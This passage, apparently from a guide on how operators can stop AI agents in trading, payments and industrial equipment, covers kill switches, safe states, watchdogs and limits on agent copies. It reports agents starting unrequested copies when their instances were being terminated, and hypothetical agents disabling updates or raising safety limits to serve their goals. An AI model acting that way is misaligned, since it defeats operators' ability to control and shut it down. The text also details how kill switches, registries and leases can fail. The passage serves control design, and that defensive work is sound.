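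If a firm cannot reach its own orders, the exchange can cancel them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have a kill function for when a member asks because a technical fault prevents it from deleting its orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or when the exchange or a regulator has ordered a suspension. The firm should know before an emergency whom to call at each exchange and how to prove that the request is genuine. If it trades through a broker, the broker may have to make the call.

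Many exchanges also offer cancellation on disconnect. The exchange expects a regular signal over each trading connection, and if the signals stop, it cancels the orders that arrived through that connection. This protects a firm whose trading system crashes while its orders are exposed to price changes. It also means that cutting an agent's network access cancels its orders. A firm may have to switch the feature on, and some exchanges leave certain long-lasting orders in place. A brief network fault can also cancel orders that the firm wanted to keep, such as one meant to limit a loss. If the agent trades through a broker's server, the exchange monitors the broker's connection, which may stay up after the agent disconnects.

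None of these cancellations would have helped Knight much. Its router's orders traded almost at once, so there were probably few left to cancel at any given moment. An order can also trade before the cancel request arrives, and an agent that still has access may replace the cancelled orders.

### Why cancelling orders does not close positions

An order becomes a trade that binds both sides once another party accepts it. A firm's position is what it owns or owes as a result. Article 12 covers unexecuted orders and has no effect on positions. Article 14 requires firms to have "alternative arrangements" for managing both outstanding orders and positions, to be able to shut an algorithm down without disturbing the market, and to test these plans every year.

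Suppose the battery agent has sold 8 MWh for delivery this evening at €90 per MWh, for a total of €720 (the case and all prices are invented). An engineer then stops the agent and cancels all its open orders. This works, but it doesn't cancel the sale, and the stopped battery delivers nothing. The market operator covers the shortfall and charges the company €300 per MWh, or €2,400. The net loss is €2,400 − €720 = €1,680.

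After a stop, the operator can freeze the position, hedge it or close it. Freezing means making no more trades and leaving the position as it is. Hedging means buying protection that pays off if the position loses money. Closing the position, or selling out, means making the opposite trade. A company that has sold power would buy the same amount back.

In the example, the company can close the position by buying 8 MWh from another seller at €140 per MWh. It can hedge by paying a nearby generator €160 to stand by and supply up to 8 MWh at €150 per MWh if the battery fails. The table shows the result of each choice, ignoring the value of any power left in the battery afterwards.

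| Choice | Battery stays off | Battery returns in time |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Loses €1,680 | Gains €720 |
| Hedge | Loses €640 | Gains €560 |
| Close | Loses €400 | Loses €400 |

The best choice depends on how likely the battery is to return in time. If p is that probability, the expected result is 2,400p − 1,680 euros for freezing and 1,200p − 640 euros for hedging. Closing always loses €400. On average, closing is best when p is below 20%, hedging when p is between 20% and about 87%, and freezing only above that. At even odds, freezing loses €480 on average and hedging loses €40.

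Freezing avoids new trades, but here it relies on the battery recovering. It makes more sense when the operator does not yet know what the agent holds, because a hasty trade could increase the position instead of reducing it. The European Commission's regulation requires firms to compare their own trading logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and others, and an operator should make the same comparison before closing any position.

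Selling a large position quickly can add to the loss. Knight's mistaken trades made up more than half of all trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%, and reversing trades of that size quickly would tend to push prices the other way. A large holder may do better to hedge first, perhaps with a contract on a share index, and then sell slowly. The hedge will not match the position exactly, so some risk remains until the sale is complete.

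All of this requires a person or a simple program that can still trade. A stop that blocks every order from the company also blocks the purchase of the missing 8 MWh. One solution is a reduce-only mode, in which the broker or exchange accepts only orders that shrink a position. Another is an exception for a named person. Article 15 allows a firm to submit an order that its limits have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated individual has authorised it. An operator that has not chosen this individual before an emergency may miss the delivery hour.

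### Payments that cannot be recalled

An operator can cancel a scheduled payment but not a settled one, because the recipient already has the money. Banks can ask for it back, and some payment schemes have procedures for fraud or error, but the recipient may refuse or may already have spent it. Instant transfers settle almost as soon as the agent orders them, so an agent that can use them needs tighter limits than one that pays by scheduled transfer.

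Payments on a blockchain are usually even harder to undo. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and they accept a payment if it is signed with the right secret key. Once the network has confirmed the payment, the sender cannot reverse it and normally has no bank to ask. A bank can cancel an access token, but nobody can cancel the key to an ordinary blockchain account. If a program has copied the key, the operator has to move the remaining money to a new account before whoever holds the copy takes it.

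For this reason, giving an agent the main key to such an account is risky. The operator can instead keep the money in a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and releases funds only under set rules. The agent gets a lesser key that works only for payments to approved recipients, up to a daily cap. The owner can remove this key without moving the money. The contract can also have a pause function that blocks new payments until the owner lifts the pause, but it can't recover money already sent. Someone has to guard the pause key, because a thief could use it to block legitimate payments. A mistake in the contract's code could also defeat the cap.

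A delay limits losses more than a pause does, because it keeps payments pending instead of sending them immediately. If a faulty agent spends its full daily cap c, someone stops it after t days and each payment is delayed by d days, the unrecoverable loss is c × (t − d), or zero if d is at least t. With a cap of €10,000 and three days before anyone stops the agent, the company loses €30,000 without a delay. With a two-day delay, it loses €10,000 and can cancel the other €20,000. The delay reduces losses only if somebody reviews the pending payments and can cancel them.

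Suppliers can usually wait two days for payment, but a margin call (a demand for more collateral against a trading position) may be due within hours. The operator could pay routine invoices through the delayed route and allow urgent payments only to a short list of recipients, such as the market's clearing house. An attacker who takes over the agent could then make urgent payments only to organisations that the company already deals with.

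Stopping payments can itself cause harm. At a February meeting of the AI Consortium, a group of industry and academic members convened by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, some members questioned whether kill switches could disrupt critical functions. They gave the example of a switch that turns off one system and also impedes payments across the financial system (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). These are members' opinions, not Bank policy, and the minutes contain no case where this has happened.

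The worry seems sound for a system that many firms share, but it is much weaker for a single company's agent if the stop is narrow. Removing the battery agent's authority to pay delays a few invoices, while freezing the company's whole bank account could also hold up wages and collateral. That is also a reason to stop one agent's access rather than shut down a payment service that thousands of agents use.

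### Market-wide halts and herding

A circuit breaker protects a market by pausing all trading after prices move by a set amount. It may not stop one faulty agent whose trades are too small to move prices, but it becomes relevant if many agents fail in the same way at once.

In her June speech, Breeden said that AI agents that respond similarly to the same events could all sell together and make a fall in prices worse, especially if their objectives have drifted from those their operators or the public intended. Economists call it herding when traders move together like this. She raised market-wide halts as a question for research and did not propose a rule.

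The Bank is experimenting with simulations to find out which design features lead agents to herd. Its partners are Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. For this work, Breeden cited Project Logos, which observes agents built on language models in a simulated financial market, but she gave no results. Any results would need careful interpretation, because simulated agents may share a model or instructions more than real firms do, and that alone could cause herding.

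Breeden also raised the possibility of building public goals into the agents' objectives. This seems a less promising safeguard than an outside limit. A firm that profits from selling early in a crash has little reason to make its agent less likely to do so, and a regulator would find it hard to check whether the firm had.

Members of the AI Consortium disagreed about how new the problem is. At the February meeting, some asked whether AI created risks that ordinary algorithmic trading did not, while others pointed to scale and noted that an AI system may give different responses to the same input. By the June meeting, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), the group working on contagion had shifted its attention from whether each firm can use AI safely to whether the wider system can observe, test and contain what AI systems do. It distinguished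 failures that spread within minutes, such as an outage at a shared provider, from errors that build up slowly and become visible only when someone compares several firms. A circuit breaker that reacts to prices could help with the fast failures but would probably miss the slow errors until prices moved.

One objection to market-wide halts is that they can speed up the selling they are meant to stop. A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it, and if many traders do so, prices reach the threshold for a halt sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect. The usual example is China in January 2016. Under a new rule, a 5% move in the main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The rule closed the market on 4 January, its first day in force, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the open. The authorities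 then suspended the rule.

The rule's design probably made matters worse, though two days are not enough to show how much it contributed, since Chinese shares were already under pressure. After the first pause, prices had to fall only two more percentage points before the market closed for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to hurry. US markets use wider steps, pausing at falls of 7% and 13% and closing for the day at 20%. The 7% pause took effect on four days in March 2020, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of them. This suggests that a halt need not set off a rush to the next threshold, though it does not prove that the pauses calmed the market.

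AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect because they can read the published thresholds and act on them in seconds, and agents built on the same model might reach the same conclusion at the same time. But a pause also gives operators time to check what their agents are doing and disconnect any that are faulty. If operators don't use that time and every agent restarts with the same instructions, the selling may resume.

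A halt can also leave an individual operator worse off. If the power market stopped trading at 17:00, the battery company would normally still have to deliver the 8 MWh it had sold for that evening. With its battery out of service, it would need to buy that power, but the market would be closed. Unless it had already arranged a standby supplier, it would pay the full €300 per MWh for the shortfall.

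## How can an agent that runs physical equipment be stopped safely?

An operator can safely stop an agent that runs equipment if something other than the agent can bring the equipment to a safe state, where nothing gets worse if nobody acts. Disconnecting the agent doesn't achieve this, because many industrial controllers hold the last command they received, so a pump keeps pumping and a battery keeps discharging after the agent is disconnected.

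This affects the stopping order given earlier, which begins by blocking the agent's new actions. Suppose the battery agent has told the site controller to discharge at 10 MW and is due to lower the figure five minutes later. If an engineer closes the gateway before then, the battery keeps discharging at 10 MW because the second command never arrives. She has to take control of the equipment at the same time as she closes the gateway, using a switch or login that the agent can't access.

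### Safe states for a battery, a water pump and a chemical reactor

A battery has a fairly simple safe state, in which no power flows between it and the grid. The cooling, temperature sensors and fire detection have to stay on, because a damaged cell can keep heating up after the current stops. With those running, a healthy battery can stay in this state for days.

The safe state of a water pump depends on how much water the system stores. In July 2026, attackers disrupted the controls of water systems in several US states. ASIS's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) describes what happened in Braham, Minnesota, where the well that supplies the town's water tower malfunctioned. The tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days. Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, and residents never lost their supply.

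A pump that feeds the pipes directly has no such reserve. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert about the same attacks, reports both flooding and loss of pressure, and warns that low pressure could let untreated ground water seep into pipes. Leaving a pump on can overflow a tank, and turning off a sewage pump can make sewage back up. Many pumps can therefore stay off safely only for a limited time, roughly the stored volume (or, for a sewage tank, the empty space) divided by the flow rate.

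A chemical reactor that produces heat is the hardest of the three to stop safely. If someone cuts all power, the cooling pump and the stirrer stop, but the ingredients already inside keep reacting. The temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and produces more heat. To reach a safe state, the plant has to stop the feed and keep cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, which can take hours.

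| Equipment | If the last command continues | If all power goes off | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | It runs empty or reaches full charge | Current stops, and so does cooling | No power flow; cooling and monitoring on |
| Pump filling a water tower | The tower may overflow | The town lives on stored water | Pump off, until the tower runs low |
| Heat-producing reactor | Depends on conditions, which keep changing | Heat builds up inside | Feed off; cooling and stirring on |

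Engineers work out a plant's safe state by deciding what each valve, pump and switch should do if it loses its signal or power. They can often build that choice into the hardware. For example, springs can close the feed valve and open the cooling valve when the power fails. Engineers also have to consider start-up, cleaning and other conditions in which the usual position may be wrong. An agent makes this harder because it may combine commands in a way nobody considered. The operator can deal with this by restricting the agent to a range of commands from which the plant can always reach its safe state.

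### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1* summarises the European version. The standard doesn't cover AI agents, so the table's last column is an analogy.

| Category | How the machine stops | An agent's task that it suits |
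|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the actuators (the parts that move or switch things) goes off immediately | Running a light conveyor belt that soon stops by itself |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then its power goes off | Discharging a battery, or running a large water pump |
| 2 | The machine stops under control, and its power stays on | Feeding a reactor that still needs cooling, or moving a robot arm that may have to hold its load |

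Category 0 is quick and depends on very little equipment working, but the machine stops without control. A large pump that loses power suddenly can send a pressure surge through the pipes. Category 1 avoids this by slowing the pump first. For the battery, the site controller could lower the output from 10 MW to zero over 30 seconds and then open the switch to the grid. If there is smoke in a cabinet, 30 seconds may be too long, and category 0 is the better choice for the grid link, with cooling and fire protection on a separate supply.

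Category 2 suits a short pause. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes a robot arm that stays on its planned path as it stops and keeps power to its drives afterwards. But a machine with power can move again if a faulty program sends it a command, so the standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains that the choice of stop functions should depend on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do.

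The agent and the equipment do not have to stop in the same way. An engineer can kill the agent's process instantly while the site controller takes 30 seconds to shut down the battery. This is usually the best combination, because stopping the equipment slowly requires a working controller but not the agent. If the controller may be faulty, a timer should cut the power when the controlled stop takes too long.

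### A safety system that the agent cannot change

Hazardous plants have a separate safety system in case the ordinary controls fail. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process industries such as chemicals and oil refining.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank. An ordinary control system sets how fast the tank fills, and the tank may overflow if the control valve opens by mistake. The safety system uses its own level sensor and logic unit to close its own shutdown valve. If a broken sensor in the control system causes the tank to overfill, the safety system can therefore still detect it.

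If an agent sets the filling rate, the same arrangement protects the tank from the agent. The safety system reacts to the water level, so it responds the same way whether the agent has crashed, made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions.

The safety system works only if the agent cannot write to it. The agent may read the system's measurements, preferably over a one-way link, but it must not be able to change a limit, switch off an alarm or reset the system after a shutdown. Joint guidance on agentic AI from ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and five partner agencies describes how an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates because they cause restarts. Similarly, an agent that earns money from a battery might raise a temperature limit that keeps interrupting its sales.

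The battery agent's note about cabinet 7 is a learned precaution, not a safety function, because the agent could misread or delete it. A safety system with its own temperature sensor would disconnect the cabinet at, say, 60°C regardless of the note, and keep it disconnected until a person had inspected it.

A safety system covers only the hazards its designers identified, such as heat, pressure or a high liquid level. It won't stop an agent from wearing out a battery with needless charging or from selling power the battery can't deliver, so the operator still needs a kill switch for the agent.

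### Why a kill switch needs regular tests

A safety system is idle most of the time, so one of its parts can fail without anyone noticing. For instance, a shutdown valve may stick open, and nobody finds out until the next test or emergency. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure.

For a single channel, meaning one chain of parts with no backup, a short formula gives the average probability that the system will fail when the plant needs it. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour and τ the number of hours between tests. If failures occur at a constant rate, the probability that the channel has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The probability rises from zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next one. The average is half of that:

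PFD ≈ λτ / 2

PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. For a system that fails once per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours), the PFD is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. The system would fail in roughly one of every 230 emergencies. Testing the same equipment only every five years raises the PFD to about 0.022, or one in 46.

Lundteigen and Rausand also interpret the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as the share of time the system is out of action. Over five years, the plant is unprotected for an average of about eight days if the system is tested yearly and about 40 days if it is tested only once, at the end, and nobody knows at the time which days those are.

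The formula assumes that each test finds every fault, that repairs leave the channel as good as new, and that testing and repair take very little time. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the standard's fuller version, which also counts detected failures and the time a channel is down. The sensor, logic unit and valve each add to the probability of failure. If each had the rate used above, the total with yearly tests would be about 0.013.

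An untested kill switch loses reliability in the same way. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* describes how uncertainty about a safety system grows while it is idle, and advises engineers to recalculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD) after a missed or postponed test. Yokogawa sells such systems, but the advice follows from the PFD formula.

A software kill switch probably fails more often than once per million hours (114 years). An administrator may cancel the login it uses, or a developer may move the agent to a server the switch doesn't cover. If a change like this breaks the switch once every five years on average (an invented rate), yearly tests give a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.1, and monthly tests about 0.008. Testing the switch after every significant change would also be sensible. Tests also find design faults that make a control fail every time, like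 those Khan found in agent frameworks. The PFD formula leaves these out because it covers only random failures.

A test of the stop button should include the physical equipment. If an engineer presses the button and sees "command accepted", she has checked the software but not the switch that disconnects the battery. The full test interrupts operation, so the company can run it during planned maintenance and test the software alone more often.

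A long run of passed tests is no reason to stop testing a kill switch. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that if a part fails twice per million hours and is tested yearly, about 56 years will pass on average before a test finds a failure. A company with 25 such parts would find one about every two years, but an operator with one kill switch should expect it to pass almost every time.

In theory, a second, independent kill switch makes a failed shutdown much less likely. With the original failure rate and yearly tests, the probability that both switches have failed is about 0.000026. If one failure in ten comes from a cause they share, such as the same network or login, the probability rises to about 0.00046, still roughly a tenth of that for one switch. This increase suggests that the operator should make the second switch as different as possible, for example by using a physical switch on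 site to back up a command sent over the internet.

When a test finds a fault, the agent should not simply continue while someone repairs the switch. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that, for a two-channel system with a one-month repair, running the plant with both channels out of service adds 0.00146 to the probability of failure on demand (PFD), more than 50 times the contribution from hidden failures. Stopping the plant during the repair adds nothing to the PFD.

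### Watchdog timers

A kill switch usually depends on a person noticing a problem, whereas a watchdog timer reacts automatically when a program stops sending it regular signals. The timer counts down from a set time, and each signal restarts the count. If the count reaches zero, the watchdog triggers an action such as moving the equipment to its safe state.

In the invented example, suppose the agent adjusts the battery's output every few seconds and its process dies while the battery is discharging at 10 MW. The site controller holds the last command. If nobody notices for 30 minutes, the battery will use 10 MW × 0.5 hours = 5 MWh, a quarter of its capacity. A 60-second watchdog in the site controller limits this to about 0.17 MWh (10 MW × 1/60 hour). Lowering the output over another 30 seconds uses a further 0.04 MWh. The company may still have to pay for power it sold and cannot deliver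 (see the section on trading).

The right time limit depends on how long the equipment can safely run on an old command. A pump that fills a large tower could wait 20 minutes, while a reactor may need a response within seconds. A very short limit causes unnecessary stops, because a brief network fault looks the same as an agent that has failed.

A watchdog needs some adjustment for an agent that sleeps while its equipment runs. A 60-second limit would have stopped the battery agent's two-hour overnight charge after one minute. For scheduled work, the controller can instead require an end time with every order and return to zero at that time.

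The signal sent to a watchdog shows only that the part of the program sending it is still running. A separate thread may keep sending the signal for hours after the agent has stopped making decisions. The signal should therefore come from the main loop, after the agent has read new measurements and sent a valid command. Even then, a watchdog can't detect an agent that is running normally but making bad decisions.

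The watchdog should also be separate from any program that restarts the agent. Lu's shutdown procedure disables programs that react to a missing signal, because they may restart the agent. But a watchdog that puts the equipment in its safe state should stay on during a shutdown. If one program does both jobs, the operator has to either turn it off and leave the equipment unprotected, or leave it on and risk it restarting the agent.

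### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

The main official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and ASD's ACSC. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Europe and New Zealand helped write the advice, which is voluntary.

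The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because the models can produce false information and may not be reliable enough. They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that every process that uses AI be able to return to traditional automation or manual control. They say owners should decide in advance what drop in performance or safety will trigger that return. Owners should also add AI failures to their safety procedures and incident plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI.

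The battery agent would not fit this guidance well. The agencies expect language models to work mainly on business networks, and they prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving AI systems standing access to it. The battery agent needs access to that network to send its commands. Its operator could restrict this access so that the site controller accepts only an end time and a power figure within fixed limits. This would reduce the danger considerably, but the agent would still control equipment without a person approving each step.

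The agentic AI guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work, and having an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. Stopping works when the agent is processing an invoice, but in a plant that needs continuous control it has the same effect as a crash, so the advice is safe there only if an ordinary controller can take over.

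No grid or water regulator seems to have issued guidance in 2026 on how to stop an AI agent. The July alert from the FBI and EPA comes closest for water. It concerns cyberattacks and doesn't discuss AI, but advises utilities to practise manual operation and to routinely test fail-safe mechanisms and standby systems. In electricity, T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes a plan by EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, to develop a common risk framework and an open-source assessment toolkit. The founding members include NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, and the grid operators PJM and MISO. This industry project may inform later rules, but it imposes no duties.

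### Will people still know how to take over?

Manual control is a weak fallback if nobody has practised it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. If an agent has run a plant well for two years, the engineer who takes over in an emergency may never have run it herself.

In the water attacks, the effect on each utility depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation, according to the FBI and EPA. In Plymouth, Minnesota, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. They disconnected the devices from the cellular network and ran the sites manually until they had resolved the breach, ASIS reports. The attacks are limited evidence about stopping AI agents, because these utilities had lost ordinary controls and their staff may have had more recent practice at manual operation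 than staff at a highly automated plant would have.

The objection is strongest for chemical plants, where reaching a safe state can take skill. As Vyas and colleagues note, such plants still rely on operators for faults that the preset logic doesn't cover. Regular drills would help, and plants could combine them with tests of the kill switch. CISA and ASD's ACSC also suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses.

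The objection is weaker for the battery. A person only needs to confirm that the output is zero and the cooling is on. She doesn't have to trade power by hand at 10 MW, because a simple program can handle deliveries until the company decides what to do about the agent.

### Can someone attack the safety system?

Separate safety systems can also be attacked. In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to tamper with a petrochemical plant's safety controllers, which are meant to prevent disasters, and the plant shut down.

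More recent attacks have also interfered with shutdown functions. FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers tampered with the program files of industrial controllers and the data on operators' screens. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026), a legal summary of the federal advice, adds that they disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic without warning to operators. If a plant keeps its shutdown logic in the same controller as its everyday controls, a single break-in can disable both. This is a reason to separate them, though Triton shows that separation alone is not enough.

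Many controllers have a physical key switch, and the FBI and EPA recommend leaving it in the "run" position, which blocks changes to the program. Staff should turn it only for an update and turn it back immediately afterwards. They should check the program before locking it, because the switch will otherwise lock in any changes an attacker has already made. If the switch blocks changes in hardware, neither an agent nor a remote attacker can lift the block, because someone has to turn the key by hand.

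A plant can also have protection that contains no software, which would still work if someone had rewritten every program on the site. A relief valve opens when pressure pushes hard enough against its spring, and a fuse melts when too much current flows through it. Neither can carry out a controlled stop or respond to subtle problems, so they are best used as a backup to the other safeguards.

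## How should operators count and limit an agent's copies?

An operator should set one limit for all of an agent's copies, because a limit on each copy doesn't cap the total if the number of copies can grow. To enforce the shared limit, the operator needs an accurate count and must prevent the agent from starting copies without approval. A copy is any instance that starts from the agent's code or state, including a helper that does only part of the job.

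### Copies an operator wants

Most copying is deliberate. An operator may run extra instances when one can't keep up with the work. Suppose the battery company now has 40 sites and runs a copy of the agent at each (all figures for the company are invented). An agent can also start helpers, often called sub-agents, each of which handles part of a job in its own context window. A helper might read a long supply contract and return only the delivery terms. Developers also make test branches, which are copies restored from a checkpoint, to try a new model or trading method while the original keeps working.

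Even copies that operators make on purpose can cause trouble. Two instances may both pay the same invoice. A helper created to read a contract may start with all of its parent's keys, though it needs none of them. A test branch with working keys may find its old alarms and task list and begin trading with real money, so developers should remove the keys before they start it. The number of agents can also be large, with about 1,200 involved in the July 2026 incident discussed in a later section.

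### Why approving one copy does not approve the others

Copies start alike and then diverge as each writes its own notes. In the island experiment by Cloos and colleagues, the thirteen copies diverged this way within thirty hours.

In the battery company, the copy at site 3 might find that its contractor bills for cancelled visits, and write a note to check every invoice against the visit record. The copy at site 17 might find that its contractor gives a discount for early payment, and write a note to pay invoices on arrival. An auditor who approves the copy at site 3 has learned nothing about how the copy at site 17 pays invoices. An approval should therefore name the instance and the version of its memory, and lapse when the notes change substantially.

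A single shared memory would keep the copies more alike, but one false note could mislead all 40, and an attacker could reach every copy by planting text in one place. A compromise is to let each copy keep its own notes and add a lesson to the shared memory only after someone has reviewed it. The operator could also restart every copy from an approved checkpoint each week, though this would erase useful local knowledge, such as the note about cabinet 7.

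### Caps on each copy and shared budgets

A spending cap of €5,000 a day may be reasonable for one agent. But if the company gives 40 copies the same cap, together they can spend €200,000 a day without breaking any rule. If the agent can start copies itself, there is no effective limit on total spending, because every new copy adds another €5,000 a day.

Suppose the company wants to spend no more than €20,000 a day across all its sites. It could limit each of the 40 copies to €500 a day, but then no copy could pay a normal invoice of €4,200, even on a day when the other 39 spent nothing.

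Operators can limit the total that an agent's copies spend by giving them a shared budget. A program outside the agents keeps one running balance, and each copy has to reserve money from it before making a payment. The program deducts the amount if enough is left and otherwise refuses. It has to check and deduct in a single step. Otherwise, if €5,000 is left and six copies check the balance at the same moment, each could find enough for a €4,200 invoice, and together they would pay €25,200. When a payment appears to fail, the program should return the money to the budget only after the bank confirms the failure, since a retry may still go through.

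| Arrangement | Most that 40 copies can spend in a day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 for each copy | €200,000 | The total grows with every new copy |
| €20,000 split equally | €20,000 | No copy can pay more than €500 |
| €20,000 shared | €20,000 | One faulty copy can use it all |
| €20,000 shared, with at most €5,000 for each copy | €20,000 | Four faulty copies can use it all |

The best of these arrangements combines a shared budget with a cap on each copy. An outage of the budget program still stops every payment, so the route for urgent payments described earlier needs its own small allowance. If all the copies pay from one bank account, a daily cap at the bank can serve as the shared budget or back it up. Operators can limit other totals in the same way, such as the amount of power the copies sell or the number of orders they send.

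### Why mistakes do not average out

The errors of 40 copies can cancel out if some copies pay too much for power and others too little. The more similar the errors are, the less they cancel.

Let s be the standard deviation of one copy's daily error, which is roughly its typical size in euros. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. For N copies, the variance of the total error (the square of its standard deviation) has two parts. Each copy adds s², which comes to Ns². Each copy also forms a pair with N − 1 others, which adds N(N − 1)rs². The square root of the sum is the standard deviation of the total:

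s√(N(1 + (N − 1)r))

The table gives the result for 40 copies. The last column is the number of independent copies that would average out errors equally well, N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of total error | If s = €1,000 | Equivalent independent copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3s | €6,300 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 14s | €14,000 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 28.6s | €28,600 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 38s | €38,000 | 1.1 |

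Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the typical total error. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the company assumes 0, it will set aside only about a sixth of the money it needs to cover a bad day.

The errors of one agent's copies are probably highly correlated, since the copies share a model, instructions and often the same price forecasts. No one seems to have published a measurement for trading agents, so 0.9 is only an illustration. An operator could estimate the correlation by running all the copies on the same past days and comparing their errors. It will vary with the type of error, because a wrong national price forecast affects every site, while a broken sensor affects one.

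Copies whose errors are highly correlated are also poor at checking one another. If the correlation (r) is 0.9, averaging the estimates of 40 copies reduces the typical error by only 5% compared with using one copy. A different model with a separate source of data would probably be a better check than 39 more copies.

The formula assumes that every copy has the same typical error and that the errors of every pair are equally correlated. It also measures only how errors vary around their average. If every copy overpays by €50 a day, the company loses €2,000 a day whatever the correlation.

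### Counting copies and controlling their creation

Operators usually count agents by keeping a central list, called a registry. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* recommends recording each agent's identifier, owner, dependencies, capabilities and lifecycle stage, from development to decommissioning. It warns against failing to update the registry after launch and letting retired agents keep running with active permissions.

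AWS suggests reviewing the list of agents every quarter, which may be often enough to find forgotten agents but is far too slow for copies that can start within seconds. An operator that allows copying needs an entry for every instance, not just every agent. Each entry should name a responsible person, the instance's parent (the instance that asked for it) and the original agent from which all the copies descend.

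The registry will stay accurate only if nothing can start a copy without creating an entry. So the agent should have no login that lets it start servers or new instances. Instead, it can send a request to a separate creation service, which checks the quota, writes the registry entry, issues limited keys and then starts the copy. The service should write the entry before starting the copy because a crash between those steps then leaves an entry for a copy that doesn't exist, which is harmless. In the reverse order, a crash could leave a working copy that the registry doesn't list.

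The quota should cover the original agent and all its descendants together. If each instance may start up to three copies, there can be 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 instances after three generations and 121 after four.

Operators can add protection by giving each instance a lease, which is permission to act that expires unless the operator's system renews it. With a ten-minute lease, the gateway refuses any action from an instance whose last renewal was more than ten minutes ago. The renewal service should check the registry before each renewal so that an unlisted copy soon loses access. If leases are very short, a brief fault in the renewal service would stop every copy at once. The expiry of a lease also does not cancel pending actions.

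The count and the lease can both fail when two instances share an identity. If an engineer restores a saved image of a whole server, two instances may run with the same identifier and keys while the registry lists only one. The renewal service can detect the duplicate by issuing a new single-use code at each renewal. Once one instance has used the code, the other's attempt to use it fails and alerts the operator. The next section covers how to prevent duplicates during a planned move.

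To stop an agent and every instance descended from it, the operator first turns off the creation service so that no new copies appear during the search, and then blocks each instance. One missing registry entry can hide more than one copy. Suppose agent A starts helper B, and B starts helper C. If B's entry is missing, a search from parent to child stops at A and misses C, even though C has a correct entry. If every entry also records the original agent, the operator can find C but still not B.

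| Control | Effect of an unlisted copy |
|---|---|
| Named owner | Nobody is responsible for the copy |
| Quota | The count is too low, so the service may allow too many copies |
| Shared budget | The total still holds if the copy has no other way to pay |
| Lease | The copy loses access when its lease ends, unless it holds a key that works without one |
| Family-wide stop | The search misses the copy and perhaps everything it started |

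The operator can look for gaps in the registry by comparing it with lists that other systems keep, such as running processes at the hosting company, keys issued by the vault, and active logins at the market and the bank. An unexpected rise in the cloud bill is also a clue. If an emergency comes before the operator has resolved the differences, blocking all the accounts the agent uses is safer than blocking copies one by one. Blocking the accounts also stops healthy copies, so each site needs its fallback controller.

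### Have agents made copies nobody asked for?

In tests, agents have made more copies than their tasks needed. The closest evidence to an operator's situation comes from *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), in which Zhang, Yu and colleagues placed agents in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers whose software can start and stop copies of a program on command. They tested 21 models, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each ran ten times in each of two settings, with instructions that did not mention copying.

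In the load setting, requests built up and the agent had to restore its service to a healthy state. Three instances were enough to do this. In the termination setting, an automatic process kept removing the agent's instances to save resources, and the agent had to keep its service available. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Runs with excess copies, load setting | Runs with excess copies, termination setting |
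|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
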